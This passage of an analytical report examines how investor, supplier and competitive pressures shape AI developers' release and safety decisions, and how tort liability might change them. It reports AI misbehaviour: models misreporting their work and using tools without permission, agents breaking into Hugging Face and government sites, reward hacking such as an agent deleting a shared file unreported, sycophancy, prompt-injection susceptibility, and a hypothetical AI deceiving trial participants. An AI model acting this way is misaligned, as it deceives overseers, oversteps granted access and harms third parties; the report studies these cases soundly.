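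Several years of slow growth could make these commitments hard for Anthropic to meet. Those due before the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, well above what it has in hand, and it must also pay staff and other costs. The contracts therefore give it a strong reason to oppose a long industry-wide slowdown, but a much weaker reason to skip a few weeks of tests. A rule that slowed every developer would protect Anthropic from losing customers to rivals, but it would not reduce what Anthropic owes under the contracts.

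OpenAI depends more on new money. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. That sum alone would cover eleven quarters of such losses, so OpenAI is not close to running out of money either. But a company that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors again before the money is gone, and a new model is the most obvious thing to show them. The pressure to release one grows if investors become less generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) described the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round as a reduced target.

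Debt spreads the same dependence to companies that build no models. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank was concerned about financial stability and did not claim that debt makes developers release models early. The connection is indirect, because companies that borrowed to build a large developer's data centres may struggle to repay if the developer's growth stalls. Lenders, however, have more reason than shareholders to want caution, because they receive the same interest however well a model sells but can lose their money if a disaster ruins the borrower.

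### Suppliers who are also investors

The buyers in the private sale of Anthropic shares in November were Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon took no part in the sale but owns about 14.6% of Anthropic from earlier investments, and Google owns about 13.4%. Investors that also supply Anthropic's computing benefit from its growth through both their shares and their sales.

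Google's financing has the clearest link to the pace of sales. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic could ask Google for up to $20 billion more if it met targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, among other conditions. Google could defer the funding tied to any targets Anthropic missed. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. The figures are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long a release would have to be delayed to put the money at risk. Google's share purchase in November provided $10 billion of this money in cash, leaving $10 billion subject to conditions.

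Amazon offers up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, releasing each one when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. These terms reward expansion directly and early release only indirectly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the contracts that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The loans carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion borrowed becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. Anthropic therefore needs less cash now but will need more revenue later to repay the debt.

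Not all of the suppliers' interests favour an early release. Google's cloud business receives its minimum payment whether Anthropic releases its next model in March or June, and Google would probably gain customers for its own Gemini models if Anthropic waited. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) noted that Anthropic warned investors of the opposite danger, that suppliers who compete with it could put their own computing needs first. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, so it gains more from fast spending across the industry than from Anthropic beating OpenAI.

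Suppliers also have few formal ways to force a decision. Their shares carry no vote on general matters. Their contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent, but Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Staff with shares, and results every quarter

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, so they have a personal stake in its valuation. To use invented figures again, an engineer with $3 million of Anthropic shares would lose $120,000 if a month's delay lowered the share price by 4%. If skipping the tests added a 5% chance of a scandal that halved the price, the expected loss would be $75,000. On money alone, the engineer would prefer to release. Shares also give staff a financial reason to prevent accidents, but harm to outsiders counts only as far as it lowers the share price.

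Donations weaken this motive without removing it. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). This reduces how much they personally gain from a higher share price, but a founder who hopes to fund good causes still has a reason to want more money to give.

Since the share offering, Anthropic has had to publish results every three months. In the worked example, moving a release from September to October takes $600 million out of the third quarter. That is slightly more than Anthropic's actual operating loss for the quarter, so a one-month change could decide whether a company of its size reports a profit or a loss. Managers who expect investors to react badly may rush a release due near the end of a quarter, even if the date does not affect the company's long-term value.

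When its share price falls, a company keeps the cash it has but must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Anthropic would have to sell about 3.3% of itself to raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly what the November offering implied, and 5% at a valuation of $1 trillion. It has just raised $117 billion, though, so it has little immediate need to sell more shares.

Going public may also make some kinds of recklessness harder to hide. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that public companies face many more questions and answer them partly to win investors' trust. How much this helps depends on what investors ask about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

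### Revenue from time spent with a chatbot

The way consumers pay can also affect how a model behaves. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten conversations a month as for a thousand, but the company has to pay for the computing each conversation uses. In any one month, the most profitable subscriber is one who hardly uses the service. But people who rarely open an app tend to cancel, so the company wants subscribers to form a habit, though not necessarily to talk for hours. Advertising rewards time spent in the app more directly, as it does for social networks.

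Both effects probably apply to OpenAI, which gets about half its revenue from consumers and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its published advertising principles say that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders would need to see its internal targets and experiments to check this. Anthropic has less to gain from long chats because most of its revenue comes from businesses. Charging by the token gives it a reason to favour long answers and agents that use many tokens, but business customers will notice if they are paying for useless text.

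The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too eager to please is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users seemed to like it. The episode shows that training on users' approval can produce a worse model, and that a company may trust popularity over its testers' doubts. It does not show that OpenAI was trying to increase revenue or time spent, and the company withdrew the update within days of release, once people complained. The lawsuits over chatbot injuries may produce better evidence of companies'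 motives if courts order them to hand over internal documents.

### Investor pressure on the record

The documents show that Anthropic has large fixed commitments, that some of its funding depends on revenue, and that it told investors it must grow rapidly. None of them records an investor or supplier demanding that Anthropic release a particular model sooner or shorten its tests. It is reasonable to infer from these terms that investors cause early releases, since people who know what their backers want seldom need an explicit order. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the dangers of AI and how much it would sacrifice for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic was already adjusting its message to investors before it had public shareholders.

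Much of the commentary on Anthropic's share offering is prediction. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics said that listing would test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance their interests with its stated public purpose. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Growth had slowed in the meantime, so the shortfall is weak evidence of what investors think of the public purpose.

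Investors also have reasons to want caution. Morningstar's analyst treated reports of AI models going rogue as a risk to Anthropic's shareholders, who would bear part of the cost of lawsuits, lost contracts and new restrictions. Axios expected most large institutions to buy shares across the AI industry. An investor who owns shares in every leading developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another, but loses on all of them if an accident at one damages the industry. In Gan's model, such an investor would want something close to the much slower joint pace. Whether fund managers think this way is unknown, and a fund that owns every developer still profits if the industry grows faster.

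Shareholders of either kind would struggle to impose their view on Anthropic, because its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. That control lets the founders accept a bad quarter to allow a longer test, but it does not give them a reason to. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Founders who believe this would be in a hurry even without pressure from shareholders.

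## What companies have done under pressure

Race models and supply contracts can reveal a developer's reasons to hurry, but only its conduct shows whether it acts on them. Its conduct is most informative when a safety promise starts to hurt its business, because it then has to keep the promise, change it or explain itself. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten promises with their rivals in mind. OpenAI has also cancelled the release of a finished model shortly before launch, which competitive pressure wouldn't obviously lead a company to do.

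### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the announcement, OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI presumably meant more protective than the rival's, but left the comparison unstated.

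The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. Once a rival releases an unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards may prevent far less harm, but they annoy customers just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's model creates a 4% yearly chance of a major cyberattack. If OpenAI then removed its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 4.5%, since attackers already have what they need. If the rival had kept its safeguards, OpenAI would have created the whole 4% risk by removing its own.

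But every later developer can reason the same way. If four of them each add half a percentage point, the chance reaches 6%, and each can sincerely say that its own contribution was not meaningful. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause and to a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

The clause can also be read as a warning to rivals, since a company gains less from skipping safeguards to win customers if OpenAI will follow. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold each other to a slower pace in a similar way. On either reading, the clause shows how OpenAI expects to respond to competition but does not itself lower any safeguard. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, outsiders should at least learn of it because of the second condition.

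### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause training if safety measures fell behind. Earlier versions, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

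*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the other changes. Anthropic no longer promises to adopt some safeguards it had committed to, and instead recommends them to the whole industry. One of them is Security Level 4, the research organisation RAND's demanding standard of protection against theft. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has a section on external review.

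In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. According to Semafor, an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a blog post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe.

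That argument needs two assumptions. The first is that rivals would not slow down much if Anthropic did, and the race models give different results on this. The second is that Anthropic's presence among the leading companies does more good, through its research and example, than its AI models do harm by speeding up the race. Its executives may be right, but they own shares in Anthropic, which benefits from the conclusion.

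Anthropic may also have had a motive unrelated to competition. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training once a model crossed a threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. Even a developer with no rivals might regret such a rule, since certainty is rarely available, and a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". However, Anthropic could have addressed that problem by adopting a more flexible rule about when to pause. The argument about competitors explains why it recast some of its obligations as recommendations to everybody.

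According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word by making the change, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion seems too strong, since a company that breaks a published promise has to explain itself and loses some trust. But only the prospect of that loss held Anthropic to its promise to pause, and by February 2026 the company evidently preferred to accept the loss.

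The new policy also commits Anthropic to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and Anthropic can introduce them at similar cost, GovAI reports. Anthropic should therefore adopt a rival's improvement if it is cheap, but may not if it is expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Like OpenAI's clause, which permits the company to copy rivals' weaker safeguards, Anthropic's promise puts in writing the kind of copying that Fernández Domingos and Han's players did without being told.

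### Quicker tests and a missing report

In the month OpenAI added its clause, the company was facing scrutiny over compressed safety testing and had released a model called GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of what AI can do. That may be true, but it leaves the company to decide which of its products need a report.

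It is hard to tell from a shorter testing period whether a developer tested a model less thoroughly. The revised framework relied more on automated evaluations, which can do overnight what would take a team of people weeks. A developer can therefore shorten testing without running fewer tests. But automated tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for, and can miss others that people sometimes notice when trying out a model.

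In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. It later admitted that its launch process had no specific test for flattery, and promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as reasons to block future launches.

Competition is a weak explanation for this case. OpenAI did not mention rivals in its account, and the release was a routine update to a popular product, so spending a week following up on the testers' doubts would have done the company very little harm. A company with no competitors could also have trusted its users' ratings too much. At most, years of competition may have made quick decisions a habit even when speed hardly mattered, but the published evidence can't confirm that.

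### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model completed more difficult tasks without human help than OpenAI's earlier models, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

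On its face, this contradicts the pressure account, because OpenAI loses money, depends on investors and had a more capable model ready to sell. It also kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o affair by blocking a launch over deception.

The sacrifice was probably modest, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers therefore already had new models, and they waited at most about seven weeks for the next improvement, since OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter, so if GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% (an invented figure), the cancellation cost it roughly $270 million.

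Releasing the model had meanwhile become riskier for OpenAI. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had since disclosed further cases, including agents that accessed government websites without authorisation. Industry executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI shelved the model. If the model caused another incident after OpenAI's own researchers had flagged it, the company could expect a severe reaction from courts, customers and politicians.

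In the background section's terms, G (the gain from releasing now) was fairly small, and s (the share of any harm that OpenAI expected to bear) was unusually large. Customers would also have disliked both faults, since they don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work. A company that cared only about money might therefore have made the same choice. Jain's stated reason may still have been sincere, because safety and self-interest both favored that choice.

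If a hurried release is treated as proof of pressure, and a cancelled one only as a sign that pressure was low at the time, nothing a company does could count as evidence against the theory that pressure explains companies' behavior. A fair test needs a case in which a company gave up a lot by holding back and had little to fear from going ahead.

OpenAI's pause in training comes closer to such a case. A week before the shelving, the company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Such a pause can delay every later model, so a long one would hurt the company. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough, and the recent incidents had given it many reasons for fear.

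Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model may be the best example of restraint. The company trained the model in 2022, before any similar chatbot had a mass audience, but kept it for safety research and so gave up a real chance to be first. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The delay is evidence against the view that competitive pressure drives companies' decisions, though Anthropic's reason for ending it supports that view. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 out of concern about misuse, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the company had no products to sell at the time.

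### Cheating rates under the same competition

If competition largely determined how careful developers are, companies competing for the same customers should produce models that behave about equally well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures one kind of behaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

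*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating in 11 simulated environments, with Gray Swan running each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

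| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The scores are imprecise. For example, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Small differences near the top therefore mean little, but a margin of that size could not explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

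Companies in the same market therefore behave differently, or at least their models do. Competition evidently leaves developers some room to choose, so "everyone has to cut corners" is a poor excuse for a rate of 50%. Competition could still explain the difference if it puts more pressure on some companies than on others. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is weak stays in contention by taking fewer precautions, and the high scores of Grok and the open-weight models would fit that pattern.

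Pressure from rivals and investors doesn't explain Google's results well. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are 55 points apart, while Neon and OpenAI's best model are only 7 points apart. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. A company faces much the same rivals and investors with each model, so the differences between its models must come largely from other factors, such as training method, model size or how recently the company learned to fix the fault.

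The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's models performed best in another Gray Swan test, which covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Testers took control of Gemini 4 Argon within 15 different attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

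The two leaders look much worse in other tests of cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects several. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a different test, and it judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

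In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The lowest reward hacking rate was 0%, for a Claude model. Rates for Claude models alone therefore range from 0% to about 80%, depending on the model and the test, so a single tracker is not enough to determine which company is the most careful.

Gray Swan's independence has limits too. It funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check the scores more easily.

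Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. This is plausible for cheating, because faked work hurts business customers. The same commercial incentive may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic score well on cheating after loosening their written commitments. Reducing faked results helps them sell agents, whereas a promise to stop training would cost them sales. A good cheating score is therefore little evidence that a company is protecting against rarer disasters.

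### Stated reasons and hidden schedules

Anthropic's revision is the only one of these cases in which a company cited competition as a reason for giving up a commitment. OpenAI's clause mentions rivals but concerns a situation that may never arise. The missing GPT-4.1 report and the GPT-4o update both came while companies were racing, but nothing published shows that the race caused either.

The reasons companies give for their decisions are imperfect evidence, because they can exaggerate the effect of competition or hide it. Blaming competition sounds better than admitting to wanting revenue, and a developer that cut its tests short to beat a rival would seldom announce it.

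Internal schedules would be better evidence of how competition affects testing. If a developer usually tested its models for six weeks but, over several releases, tested for only two whenever a rival had just announced a launch, that would be strong evidence that competition shortens testing, whatever reasons the company gave. Outsiders see the release date, but they do not normally see when the model was finished, when managers fixed the date or which tests they dropped. They may also never hear of a model that a company quietly abandoned. Both restraint and haste that did no visible damage are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests.

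Evaluators working inside a company could see some of this. Anthropic has agreed to let them in, but *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. To help settle whether competition shortens testing, evaluators would need access to launch schedules as well as models, and permission to publish their findings.

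## How legal liability changes a developer's calculation

A developer that cuts its tests short risks embarrassment if an evaluator finds out, and legal liability adds the risk that victims will sue and make it pay compensation. Liability therefore raises s, the share of the harm that a developer expects to bear, as defined in the background section. How much it raises s depends on what victims must prove and whether the developer has enough money to compensate them. Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule works best and how much any rule can reduce the largest risks.

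### The Hand formula

The usual way to analyse this comes from a 1947 American case, United States v. Carroll Towing. A barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner owed this care if its burden, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* presents this as the most common economic definition of negligence. Most precautions reduce a danger without ending it, so P here means the reduction in probability that the precaution brings. Care requires the precaution when

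B < P × L.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 3% to 2%. It prevents $100 million of harm on average (1% of $10 billion), so a careful developer would adopt it. A developer that pays in full for any harm saves $100 million on average by adopting the safeguard, so it does, while one that never pays saves nothing and skips it. A developer that expects to pay for 30% of harms saves only $30 million, so it also skips the safeguard, at an average net cost to society of $60 million. It would adopt the safeguard only if it expected to pay for more than 40% of harms.

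A share of 30% could mean that most victims never sue or cannot prove their case. It could also mean that the developer has only $3 billion to pay a $10 billion claim.

### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Under strict liability, the court has to decide only whether the model caused the harm and how large the harm was. The developer also bears the risk that remains after it has taken every sensible precaution. If that risk is a 2% chance of a $10 billion harm, the expected loss is $200 million. Under negligence, the court must also judge whether the developer should have adopted the safeguard, so it has to estimate the safeguard's cost, the probability of harm and the size of the loss for a technical decision made years earlier. If the developer did adopt the safeguard, the victims bear the remaining $200 million expected loss.

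| Average cost to the developer, in $ million | Skip the safeguard | Adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, pays for all harm | 300 | 240 |
| Strict liability, pays for 30% | 90 | 100 |
| Negligence, pays for all harm | 300 | 40 |
| Negligence, pays for 30% | 90 | 40 |

The developer that pays for 30% of harms adopts the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability, because under negligence adopting it frees the developer from all liability. Negligence's advantage depends on how courts treat causation. In principle, a victim must show that the missing safeguard caused the injury. If courts could apply that test exactly, a careless developer would pay only for the one accident in three that the safeguard would have prevented. Skipping the safeguard would then cost $30 million instead of $90 million, and the developer would skip it under either rule.

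A negligence rule also depends on courts setting the right standard of care. The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small errors in applying the Hand formula substantially distort how much care people take, including when the errors are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

Negligence and strict liability differ most in how they affect the amount of a risky activity people undertake. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger more pedestrians, but almost no judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every accident, and so would take the detour only if the view was worth the added risk. Strict liability can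 also change which activity people choose. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the example of a pet tiger. The owner must pay if it bites someone, no matter how carefully it was kept, so a person who knows this may buy a poodle instead.

For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to release a model. Suppose the model in the example would earn $150 million after the cost of the safeguard. Under negligence, the developer releases it and keeps the $150 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $200 million for the remaining risk, so it holds the model back. That is the better result if nobody else would gain from the release. But if customers would gain $120 million more than they pay, society loses a net benefit of $70 million.

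Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has argued that negligence fails when harm comes from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless, just as a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpreventable. The developers who were sued each said they had taken reasonable precautions.

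A jury would probably punish a company for releasing a model that it knew it could not control. Negligence is harder to apply to models whose benefits justify some danger, because a court would have to weigh the whole model's benefits against its risks. If it found the release justified, the victims would get nothing. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safeguards, whereas a court judging reasonable care mostly asks whether they used established ones.

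### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost (the "cheapest cost avoider"). For a fault in the model itself, this is usually the developer. Suppose 500 hospitals use a model that sometimes misreads doses. If each spends $200,000 on extra checks, the total is $100 million, while the developer might fix the fault once for $40 million. The developer also knows how it trained the model and sees failures from all its customers.

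Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, extends this reasoning to some harms that begin with a customer's actions. The US Supreme Court has held that a company that sold bare metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn of asbestos in parts that another manufacturer added later. Sharkey suggests by analogy that the developer of an image generator may have a duty to add safeguards or warnings once it learns that customers are retraining the generator to make sexual images of children.

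The deployer is better placed to prevent harm when the danger comes from its own changes or circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The university can test the result on its own patients, but the developer may not know what data the university used. Making the developer pay for every such mistake would discourage it from sharing models with universities. A user is likewise better placed to prevent harm when only the user knows what the output is for, as when someone uses a coding lesson to break into a bank. Strict liability for developers can also weaken deployers' incentives to take care, because a hospital has less reason to check a dose if someone else will pay for the error.

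A developer with more bargaining power than its customers can use contracts to make them reimburse whatever it pays in damages, even if they could have done nothing to prevent the harm. A model strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, would void contracts that force others to do this for the most advanced AI models.

Someone must also be able to insure the remaining risk. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) argues that a company selling AI financial advice should not have to cover its customers' losses when markets fall, because it cannot control the market and no insurer can cover everyone's losses at once. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by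 more than the added safety is worth. These arguments favour different rules for different uses of AI, which Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also recommend in *Untangling AI Liability*.

### Weil's proposal for charging for near misses

Weil's proposal is the most developed one for using liability against catastrophic risk. It starts from the claim that developers create risks for outsiders and do not bear them, which makes the risks an externality. A tax suits some externalities, such as carbon dioxide emissions, because a tonne does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI is mostly the reverse, because the danger added by one training decision is hard to measure in advance, but courts can often trace a harm afterwards to a particular system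 and its developer.

Weil also argues that negligence law leaves too many of these harms uncompensated. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, a victim would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, declining to build the system doesn't qualify. Ramakrishnan disputes this reading of the law. Weil would instead apply strict liability, either through legislation or by persuading courts that building unpredictable AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

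It may be hard to persuade courts to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually do not apply the rule to makers of dangerous objects once those objects have been sold. Judges also tend to reserve the rule for uncommon activities, so the argument for including AI weakens as more companies build powerful models. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that judges are wrong to limit the rule in this way.

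Strict liability would still not make developers pay for the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer be working. Weil concludes that the law must make developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

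In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000 for their own injuries.

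The example leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. If it was certain to happen, the company could expect to pay $2 billion and would take the whole risk into account. If there was only a 10% chance of the accident leading to a successful lawsuit, the company would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of what the risk was worth. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which many developers could not pay.

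The award also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, their estimates imply punitive damages of $200 million and $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict their rules should be, and have to make them before any failure has provided evidence of the risk. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation because it seems less speculative. However, a rough guess can be enough for a regulator to require an inexpensive test, while a jury has to turn its estimate into a specific sum.

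Existing law makes such awards difficult to obtain. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Judges have also been reluctant to approve punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and the award in the example is 200 times as large. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do it. A statute might not fully overcome the judges' reluctance, since it comes partly from the constitutional right to due process.

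Weil acknowledges that the proposal fails if developers expect few near misses. An AI system capable of a catastrophe might behave well until it could cause one, leaving no smaller accident to punish. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how much the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would find that difficult to judge, but without such a link the damages could lead companies to hide warning signs.

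### Developers that cannot pay

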